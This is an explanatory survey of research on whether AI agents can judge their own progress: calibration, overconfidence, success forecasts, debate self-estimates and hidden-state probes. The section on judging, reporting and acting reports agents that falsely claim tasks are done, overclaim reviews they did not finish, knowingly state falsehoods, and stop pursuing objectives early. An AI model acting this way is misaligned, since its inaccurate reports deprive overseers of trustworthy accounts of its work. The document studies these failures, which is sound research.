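# Can AI systems tell whether they are making progress on open research problems?

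## What it means to judge one's own progress

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. By 2026, agents were working for hours or days at a time on problems in mathematics, programming and machine-learning research, including some that nobody had solved. The people who start these runs often have little to judge them by except the agent's own reports, such as a forecast at the start, a progress note midway, or a claim at the end that the work is done. How far to trust these reports is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret without first deciding what "progress" means on a problem whose answer is unknown, and what has failed when a report turns out to be wrong.

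### Long tasks without an answer key

Researchers usually measure the length of a task by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a model's "50%-task-completion time horizon", which is the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

A model working on a long task runs inside a scaffold (many papers say "harness"), the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a budget. The scaffold also determines when the model has to assess its work and what happens as a result, which can include ending the run. In early trials for *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) noticed that agents often stopped without a complete submission. They therefore relaunched each agent in the same workspace for up to five rounds, stopping sooner if the agent judged its own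 submission complete.

Their benchmark consists of open problems, which are research questions with no known answer when the work begins. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers. Nine agents attempted each one, taking about 14 hours per attempt on average. Most benchmarks compare an agent's work with something a person has already done, such as a published result or a reference solution, but these problems had neither. About half also had no number to improve. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, and must work out which experiment would answer that. The scientists therefore wrote down the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet, and an automated judge graded the submissions against them. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions.

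Some open problems have a checker, a program or person that can decide whether a proposed solution is right. For example, a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, even if no one has proved the theorem before. Such a checker accepts or rejects a finished proof but doesn't measure how close an unfinished one is to completion.

### Progress as a change in the chance of success

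A usable definition comes from work on mathematics problems with known answers. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, defined the progress of a step as the change it makes in the likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer:

progress of a step = P(success | work including the step) − P(success | work before the step)

Each probability is the fraction of rollouts that end in a correct answer when the agent continues many times from the same point in its work, where a rollout is one such continuation. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution in the same way and estimates it from a limited sample of rollouts.

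Whether a step makes progress depends on how much it changes the chance of success, not how high that chance is afterward. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a step from one partial solution lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from another raises it by 0.20. A search that keeps whichever result has the highest chance of success can keep the harmful step, because that step started from the better partial solution.

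Suppose an agent has to prove a theorem. Induction looks natural but does not work, while a counting argument does. Out of 100 rollouts from a blank page, 80 try induction and stay with it until the budget runs out. The other 20 try the counting argument, and 10 of them finish it, so the chance of success is 10%. Now suppose that in one run the agent happens to test the induction step on a small case early on, finds that it fails, and writes that down. All rollouts from this point try the counting argument, and half of them finish it, so the chance of success is now 50%. The agent has made 40 percentage points of progress, even though nothing it has written so far will appear in the final proof.

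Suppose the agent instead writes twenty pages of definitions, easy special cases, and a reduction of the theorem to an equally hard lemma. If rollouts from page twenty still succeed 10% of the time, those pages have not improved the chance of success, and if writing them used half the budget, that chance has probably fallen. Setlur and colleagues give the smallest example, a step that merely restates the question. Lee and colleagues found that, for a given agent, neither running time nor the number of steps was meaningfully associated with the share of conditions its paper met. The comparison is across different problems, and harder ones may take longer, so it doesn't prove that the extra hours were worthless, but it does mean that hours spent are weak evidence of progress.

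The agent never sees these frequencies. It can only estimate them, and its estimate can move in the opposite direction. Before testing the small case, it might have put its chances at 70%, based on the induction. After the test, the correct estimate is 50%. An honest forecast therefore falls by 20 points at the step that helped most, because the earlier forecast was too high.

Whether a step counts as progress also depends on who continues the work. Setlur and colleagues point out that a given step barely changes the success rate of a very strong solver, which would succeed without it, or of a very weak one, which would fail even with it. A lemma that is useless to an agent with an hour left may be what a specialist needed. Any statement about progress therefore has to specify what counts as success, who continues, and with what budget. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable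 Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this for coding tasks by having models estimate their chance of success within 70 tool calls.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) argues against judging progress on long tasks by whether the latest step is correct, because many routes lead to the goal, several different actions may be right at any point, and only the outcome gives a clear label. On an open problem, there may be no way to check how a rollout ends, or every rollout may fail. In either case, progress has to be estimated without counting successful rollouts.

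### Judging, reporting and acting

Judging the state of the work, reporting that judgment truthfully, and acting on it are different abilities, and an agent can fail at any of them. An agent that announces a finished proof with a gap in it may have missed the gap, or it may have noted the gap in its written reasoning and left it out of the announcement. Another agent might find the gap and report it plainly, but stop with half its budget unused.

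In 1990 the psychologists Nelson and Narens distinguished monitoring, which is getting information about how a task is going, from control, which is adjusting behaviour in response. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) used this distinction to build a test in which a language model answers a question and then keeps or withdraws the answer. DeepSeek R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers on five of the test's six tasks, though on four of those its answers were all correct. Five of the 20 models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli describes this second pattern as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model with no monitoring at all would behave the same way, so behaviour alone often cannot show which ability failed.

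Better evidence comes from experiments that observe two of the abilities, judging and acting on the judgment, separately. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, chosen so that each model could fulfil about half of them. The models accepted or declined contracts roughly rationally given the probabilities of success they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so their decisions were still poor. The models thus acted soundly on bad judgments, although Barkan and colleagues caution that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever guides its choices. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports something similar in small open models. Their stated confidence did not reflect their own reasoning errors, yet they changed course when the experimenters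 inserted a marker of low confidence into the reasoning. They also changed course when the reasoning up to that point was correct, which reduced their accuracy.

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, found the opposite fault. Nine models rated their confidence before and after answering. Higher ratings went with more correct answers, but the amount of reasoning did not consistently follow the ratings. The researchers then added a small external controller that used the ratings to decide when to try again. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on three benchmarks from 48.3% to 56.9% without changing the model. Extra attempts explain part of that gain, since making four attempts and combining them reached 53.7%. But the controller averaged only 2.4 attempts and still scored higher, so the ratings held information that the model had not been using.

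In research settings the same faults are more complicated. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of the program that launches them, and then built its completion check from the launcher's list. The check came back "41/41". The agent had misjudged its progress, and the error was easy to miss because it had run a check. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded that its method missed a required target and did worse on all three materials chosen to test whether it would transfer. It then wrote the paper around those results. Reporting a negative result is good science, but Lee and colleagues object that the agent stopped pursuing the objective even though it had no time limit. They saw such stopping in 34 of the 64 runs they inspected, and overly lenient checking in 58.

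AI agents can misreport their work even when they could easily check the facts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents collections of files to review and compared each final response with the record of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs the agent had not opened every file, and in just over half of those runs it explicitly claimed a complete review. The agent could have checked this claim against its own tool calls, so difficulty of judgment is a weak excuse. However, the study's comparison does not show whether the agent checked. *Trilemma* (2026), an experiment that set honesty, confidentiality and task completion against one another, comes closer to isolating a failure of reporting. Of 41 agents that made a specific false claim, 20 had acknowledged in their written reasoning beforehand that it was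 false. The experiment did not involve research, so it does not show how often this happens in research.

In many real cases, it is unclear whether an agent that falsely reports success has misjudged its work or knows the report is false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and falsely reported "Done", although the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch. The agent may have judged the work by its tests and never checked where the changes went.

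### When a judgment is made

Systems judge their progress at four kinds of moment, with different information available at each and a different decision at stake.

- Before the work, a system can estimate its chance of success from the problem statement and whatever it can look up. The estimate bears on whether to start at all. This is a success forecast in its purest form, since there is no work yet to admire.
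- During the work, it can revise the forecast in the light of partial results. The decision is whether to continue, change method or call for help.
- At a completion claim, the system states that the task is done or the problem solved. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the result or pay for a check.
- In choosing or dropping a direction, it compares the present line of work with others it might pursue. A forecast for one line is not enough here, because a 10% chance is worth keeping if the alternatives stand at 2%.

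*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three moments with a single quantity, the probability that an agent succeeds given the information available when it makes the estimate. Before the work, that information is a task description and a code repository that the agent may read but not run. Partway through, it includes the actions so far, and at the end, the proposed solution. Choosing a direction fits this scheme less well, and this is also where judging is hardest to separate from acting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents sent their draft papers out for AI review, received negative assessments, added caveats to the existing findings and continued in the same unpromising directions.

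### Scoring forecasts

Calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often its claims come true. If it is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it makes at 70% come true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures, whatever the average level. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked success received a higher forecast than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every success received a higher forecast than every failure. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate.

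The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. For N forecasts pᵢ, with outcome yᵢ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a system that always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of success is q and a system states p, its expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. The score therefore favors honest forecasts, which makes it attractive as a training reward.

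In the invented example below, two systems forecast the outcomes of the same ten tasks, three of which end in success. The last column shows System A's forecasts with 45 points subtracted from each.

| Task | Solved? | System A | System B | A minus 45 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | yes | 90% | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | yes | 80% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 | no | 85% | 30% | 40% |
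| 5 | no | 75% | 30% | 30% |
| 6 | no | 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 7 | no | 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 8 | no | 65% | 30% | 20% |
| 9 | no | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 10 | no | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Average forecast | | 75% | 30% | 30% |
| Overconfidence | | +45 points | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Brier score | | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

System A is badly calibrated but discriminates very well. Of the 21 possible pairs of one success and one failure, it orders 20 correctly, and its only error is on tasks 3 and 4. System B's forecasts match the base rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but don't help in choosing between tasks. B still has the better Brier score, because the score heavily penalizes A's confident misses. Subtracting 45 points from each of A's forecasts preserves their order and gives a better score than either system's original forecasts. No such correction can fix B's forecasts,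 because they contain no information about which tasks are more likely to succeed.

When Kaddour and colleagues instructed reviewing agents to look for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts of success fell by 11 points on solutions that worked and by 12 on solutions that failed. The forecasts became better calibrated but no better at distinguishing the two groups.

Success on open problems is rare, so some of these scores can look better than they should. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a system that answers 1% every time has a Brier score of about 0.01 without identifying which attempts will succeed. AUROC can also mislead, because a system can score high by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Hathidara therefore also compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which is more relevant to someone with several attempts under way on a single problem. All of these measures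 require known outcomes. A correction like the 45 points above has to come from tasks with known results or from tests that need no known answer, and a correction that fits solved exercises may not fit an unsolved problem.

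## Forecasts of success before, during and after a task

Researchers can test an agent's judgment by asking it to forecast its chance of success, letting it work, and comparing the forecasts with the results. They have mostly done this on coding tasks, where tests decide whether a solution works. In nearly all of these experiments, the agents forecast more success than they achieved. Showing them more of the work raised or lowered their forecasts, sometimes by a lot, but it seldom made them much better at telling which attempts would succeed.

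### Before the work

Barkan and colleagues first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for their percentage chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems in a single attempt. The prompt told the models not to solve the problem yet, and warned that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake. Each model then attempted the problems separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could have used it to solve such short problems before giving a number.

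Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher forecasts, on average, to the problems they could solve. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker Claude models to the stronger ones. The stronger ones also seemed better at distinguishing problems they could solve from those they couldn't, although most Claude models still did this less well than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

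Kaddour and colleagues used longer tasks, 100 problems from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark whose solutions change about 107 lines of code across four files on average. Before the work began, a new agent built on the same model as the working agent forecast the chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex forecast 70% success and achieved 35%. Claude Opus 4.5 forecast 64% and achieved 27%. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99% against a success rate of 22%, so they could barely rank one task above another.

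### What experience of failure changes

In their experiment with paid coding contracts, Barkan and colleagues also tested whether failure makes forecasts more cautious. In each run, a model was offered nine contracts in a row and could still see the earlier contracts, its code and the results. It learned a contract's result only if it had accepted the contract. The researchers instructed it to treat past failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence. For most models, they drew the contracts from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable problems.

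A perfect forecaster would average 50% here, but every model's average forecast was still higher than that at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only a little but became much more selective, accepting about half of the contracts it was offered by the fifth one, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve. Its forecasts had partly distinguished the contracts it could fulfil from the start, and it earned more by applying a stricter threshold to them. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, although their forecasts became only slightly better at distinguishing which contracts they could fulfil.

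Learning of this kind depends on hearing the result after each attempt. An agent working on an unsolved problem may never hear it.

### During the work and after it

Barkan and colleagues studied forecasts during multi-step work using 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported bug in a real code repository. The agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every tool call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its solution. The researchers told the agent that accurate estimates mattered more than success on the task, so the prompt gave it no incentive to exaggerate.

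Of ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, only four were significantly better at discrimination, or telling successes from failures, at the end of a task than at the beginning. The researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agents got to know each task. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Most of the OpenAI models discriminated better as they went on, but only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and it was the weakest of the ten at the tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their forecasts first rose quickly on tasks that would succeed, which improved discrimination. The forecasts then rose gradually on failing tasks too, until discrimination was worse than at the first step. Several Sonnet models recovered when asked to reflect on the submitted solution.

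Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts moved the other way. A separate agent made the forecasts after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and another agent reviewed the finished code change. Each cell below gives the average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets.

| When the forecast was made | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
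| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| At 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| At 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| At 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for faults | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Forecasts fell during the work for all three models, and Claude's fell below its true success rate. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The drop was a very poor guide to the outcome, because forecasts fell by similar amounts on attempts that later succeeded and on those that failed. For Claude, they fell slightly further on the successes. Forecasts jumped once the finished solution was available, by 44 points for Claude. An agent that saw only the result was far more optimistic than one that had seen most of the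 work.

The two studies' results may differ because different agents did the rating. In the first, the working agent rated its own ongoing attempt, while in the second, an outside agent read the record with instructions to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. The tasks and most of the models also differed, so the comparison cannot show that rating one's own work raises confidence.

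For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures better than the ordinary review afterward did, even though they were based on less information. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant by itself. The Brier scores, where lower is better, give a firmer result. The forecasts before the work scored 0.33 for GPT, 0.77 for Gemini and 0.34 for Claude, while stating the base rate for every task would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. No review after the work beat the base rate either. Nobody knows the base rate in advance, but a rough guess at it would have been more useful than the agents' estimates.

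Final judgments can be much better than this. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked five open-weight models for their confidence at every step of long web searches and difficult exam questions. Averaged over models and benchmarks, AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and below 0.70 at 90% of the way, but reached 0.85 at the end. Measures computed from the probabilities the models assigned to their own words did worse at every stage, although a model's internal activations may contain information that these measures miss.

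One reason for the late rise is that the agents kept changing direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% during a series of partial searches, then rose to 85% when it opened a page about the right man. The early estimates were based on searches it soon abandoned. On the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one such change of direction, and confidence became noticeably more informative after the last one. Li and colleagues therefore recommend waiting for the final answer and using the agent's confidence in it to decide whether to start again. In their trials, this worked better than intervening midway.

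The contrast with the coding reviews probably arises because answers to search questions are easier for the agent to check at the end. The agent can check whether a candidate answer fits all the clues, but a change to a large program can look right and still fail a test the agent has never seen. The same difference appears within the study by Li and colleagues, where final AUROC averaged 0.89 on BrowseComp and 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions whose answers are harder to confirm by searching. The coding reviews are probably the better guide for an open problem without a checker.

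### Asking for faults

For the last row of the table, Kaddour and colleagues changed the reviewing agent's instructions, telling it that its job was to find problems and asking for a forecast only after it had searched for them. In one task, a one-line change added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches, but the change failed. The ordinary reviewer had judged it sensible and given it an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer followed the data further, saw that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

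Across all three models, the share of failed solutions that received a forecast of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. GPT's forecasts fell about equally on good and bad solutions, and a simple statistical correction of its ordinary forecasts calibrated them far better than the new instruction did. The search for faults seems to have made the other two models' forecasts better at separating failures from successes. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, though in a sample this small those gaps could be chance. The fault-finding reviews also cost about twice as much, and the forecasts they produced were still 20 to 40 points too high.

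The instruction to look for faults also made the three models agree less often. Before the work, they agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and were right in only 13% of those. When they looked for faults, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of these. Unanimous forecasts from a panel of similar models are therefore weak evidence.

### Debates that only one side can win

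All of these experiments need a known outcome for every task. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) avoided that requirement in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* by having models compete. Ten models held 60 three-round debates on six policy motions, and after every speech the model privately estimated its chance of winning. Since one side wins and the other loses, the two true chances add up to 100%, so the estimates should average 50% across both sides, however unequal the debaters are and whoever the judge is.

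The models' average estimate of their chance of winning was 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher. Unequal opponents can't explain this, and estimates also rose from 64.1% to 75.2% when models debated copies of themselves. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average started at 50.0% and ended at 57.1%. The 50.0% may only repeat the prompt, but the reminder also slowed the later rise, and none of these debates ended with both sides above 75%.

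The timing of the question may account for part of the increase. Each model stated its chances right after writing its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always read one more speech for its own side than against it. The models apparently did not allow for the unseen speech, as a good forecaster would. An agent reviewing its own research is in a similar position, because it has written out its own case in full before anyone has written the objections.

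### Why more work can raise confidence without raising accuracy

Kaddour and colleagues propose that a finished solution anchors the judge, who then focuses on whether the code looks plausible and overlooks the reasons the task was hard. In one of their examples, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, it estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, that it did not know the exact name the browser engine used for the setting. The reviewer of the finished code found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the code failed. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, report a sharper reversal in a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. It gave itself an 18% chance on one task and solved it in 1 of 32 attempts, but then rated 31 of those attempts as successes. Both are examples the researchers selected, so they show how the error can happen but give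 little evidence of how often it does.

Favoritism toward a model's own work would produce the same pattern, and Kaddour and colleagues tested for it on 25 tasks. Both judges preferred GPT's solutions. GPT put the chance of success at 74% for its own solutions and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini put it at 91% for GPT's and 72% for its own. GPT did solve more tasks on the full set. The judges were overconfident whichever model had written the code. They therefore seem to anchor on a finished solution even when they didn't write it, which weakens the case for expecting a fresh session of the same model to see the faults.

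A second explanation is that a small drop in accuracy per step can halve the chance of completing a long task, and an agent looking at its recent steps would hardly notice the drop. If each step is right 99% of the time and the agent never repairs a mistake, it gets through 70 steps with probability 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. At 98% accuracy per step, the chance falls to 24%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that accuracy per step falls over a long task, partly because of the model's own earlier errors. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors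 the record contained, the more new errors the models made. Very large models stayed nearly perfect with a clean record, but they also got worse when the record contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

Deleting old turns from the record reduced the effect, while telling models to recheck their total at every turn did not reliably remove it. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The experiment measured accuracy but not confidence, so it can explain why the chance of success may fall during long work, but not why forecasts would fail to fall with it. The reasoning models that Barkan and colleagues tested were no better at forecasting than the others, which suggests that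 removing the effect does not fix the forecasts, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

Task difficulty also contributes to overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on question sets of varying difficulty and found them most overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones. Psychologists have known about this "hard-easy effect" in people since the 1970s. It can arise when confidence changes too little with difficulty, which makes it too high where success is rare and too low where it is common. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, their confidence averaged 34%, while the true chance was about 10%. The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, whose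 confidence on this test was close to correct on average.

This better explains why a forecast starts too high than why it climbs during the work. It still matters for open problems, because they are harder than any task on which anyone has measured these gaps.

### People before and after a task

People are overconfident too, so some of this overconfidence may not be specific to AI. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked them to estimate their number of correct answers before and after each task. One task was to identify 20 quick sketches. Another was to answer 22 trivia questions with two possible answers each. Everyone first did a short practice round with feedback, then the main round without it.

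| Task and participant | Forecast before | Estimate after | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (of 20): people | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivia (of 22): people | 11.2 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| Trivia: GPT-4o | 17.1 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 16.5 | 9.8 |
| Trivia: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
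| Trivia: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 13.2 |

On the sketches, people's estimates became more accurate with experience and both chatbots' estimates became less accurate. Gemini recognized fewer than one sketch in 20 but afterward estimated that it had recognized more than 14. On the trivia questions, both Claude models gave better estimates afterward than before, and Sonnet was underconfident throughout. People became too pessimistic and no more accurate. The trivia results therefore don't support the university's news article (Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*), which generalizes from the sketch results and reports that only the humans adjusted their expectations.

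The chatbots did better on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the sketches, people and models were about equally good at this, with AUROCs of 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT. On the trivia questions, people scored 0.50, no better than chance, and three of the four models scored higher. But people had answered barely more of these questions correctly than they would have by tossing a coin, so they had little knowledge on which to base their confidence.

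Prasad and Nguyen also compare the models with college debaters from an earlier study, who put their chance of winning at 65% on average. That is also too high, but the debaters' estimates varied far more from one debate to the next than the models' did. These results don't show how agents compare with experts on long projects. Barkan and colleagues considered human forecasts for their multi-step coding tasks too expensive to collect, and the Carnegie Mellon study used members of the public, who were paid a few cents for accuracy.

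### Do newer models forecast better?

The most recent measurements come from Suvarna and colleagues (October 2026), who asked three open-weight models to forecast their success on command-line tasks, given only the task descriptions. GLM-5.2 is a large model and among the strongest open models at such tasks. The other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the easier TBLite.

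| Model | TBLite: forecast | TBLite: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 points, much less than the small models here or the models of late 2025 on SWE-bench Pro, mostly because it solved more tasks. On TBLite the three models' forecasts differ by at most 9 points, while their success rates differ by up to 31. On one task GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21 (lower is better), and it would have scored 0.20 or lower by forecasting its overall success rate for every task. All three models did lower their forecasts for the harder benchmark, by nearly as much as their success rates fell.

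Other evidence on progress is mixed. Barkan and colleagues found steady improvement only among Claude models, and only on short tasks. Kimi K2.6 was the largest of the five models in the web-search experiments but had the lowest final AUROC on BrowseComp, at 0.79. Training can help where scale alone does not. Hathidara made a weak agent's confidence a useful early signal by rewarding the agent when its confidence matched the eventual outcome of each task.

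None of these studies tested the leading closed models of the second half of 2026. Lee and colleagues included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their open-problem runs but report no calibration figures. GLM-5.2's better calibration came largely with a higher success rate. On problems that a model almost never solves, a forecast of 80% would be as wrong as it was for the weaker models.

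## Signals of progress inside the model

The forecasts in the previous section are text that an agent writes when asked. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing that text, may contain information that the forecasts leave out. Researchers look for this information with probes, small classifiers that predict something about a task from the activations alone. Many probes score well across a set of problems, but most of the early signal disappears when researchers compare several attempts at the same problem.

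### How to train a probe

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. In the two coding models studied in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), each hidden state has 2,048 numbers.

To train a probe, researchers run a model on many tasks and save the hidden states from chosen layers at chosen tokens. They give each one a label, such as 1 if the attempt ended in a correct answer and 0 if it didn't. The usual probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

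P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b so that its probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself stays the same. Researchers keep the probe simple so that a good score reflects information already present in the hidden state rather than further computation by the probe. They then test it on new tasks. All attempts at one task have to go in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognizing the task.

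A probe that beats chance may still have learned something trivial, so it needs to be compared with stronger baselines. Retraining it on shuffled labels shows whether it can score well by fitting noise. Comparing it with a predictor that uses only the number of tokens so far shows whether the activations add anything to that count. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also uses a baseline built from the visible text, a classifier based on eleven features that include how often the model checks its work or backtracks. The most important baseline is the difficulty of the task, which can predict success without any information about the attempt.

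### A progress bar for reasoning

In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained probes to predict how much of its reasoning a model had completed. Three small models each wrote one solution to each of about 25,000 mathematics questions. Each token's label was its position divided by the length of the reasoning text, grouped into ten equal bins. Random guessing would pick the right bin 10% of the time. The best probe for each model picked it 30% to 36% of the time, and the best one for Qwen3-4B was off by about one bin on average. On texts of more than 16,000 tokens, which were not used in training, these probes' accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%.

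The researchers also trained the models to report progress themselves. They took solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, inserted the percentage completed after each passage, and fine-tuned the models on the result. The markers came at fairly regular intervals, so a model could learn to count upward from the last one. To counter this, the researchers hid some of the earlier markers at random in one version of the training.

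With this version, Qwen3-4B's progress bar was off by an average of 16 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks (a mean absolute error of 0.161). A bar stuck at 50% would be off by about 25 points if the reports were evenly spread through the text. The fine-tuned model solved 58% of the problems, compared with 63% for the original, but fine-tuning on the same solutions without markers caused a similar drop.

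The table compares the reports with two position baselines. One divides the current position by the average length of the model's solutions to that kind of problem. The other extrapolates from the model's last report. If the model reported 20% at token 1,000, the implied total is 5,000 tokens, so the prediction at token 1,500 is 30%.

| Model and benchmark | Model's reports | Average length | Extending the last report |
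|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning puzzles | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning puzzles | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

Only Qwen3-4B on mathematics clearly beat the average-length baseline. That baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses lengths known only after the runs. The last column is close to the first mainly because successive reports were consistent.

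The progress bar measured how close the model was to finishing its reasoning, so it could fill up just as smoothly on the way to a wrong answer. Qwen3-4B solved 1.8% of the puzzles, but its bar was about as accurate there as on mathematics. The bar would also move steadily toward 100% for an agent that wrote pages of useless definitions before giving up.

Prompting an agent to report its progress, without fine-tuning, gives uneven results. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents tag each message with the stage their task had reached. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 were right at most 12% of the time in the middle of a task and at least 87% of the time once it was complete. GPT-6 Astra named every middle stage correctly but recognized completion only 48% of the time.

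### One partial solution, several correct labels

Even a perfect forecaster could not match these labels exactly. If a model has written 3,000 tokens, its progress is 75% if it needs 1,000 more, but 33% if it takes a longer route and needs 6,000 more. Both continuations may be plausible, but the training set includes only the one the model produced.

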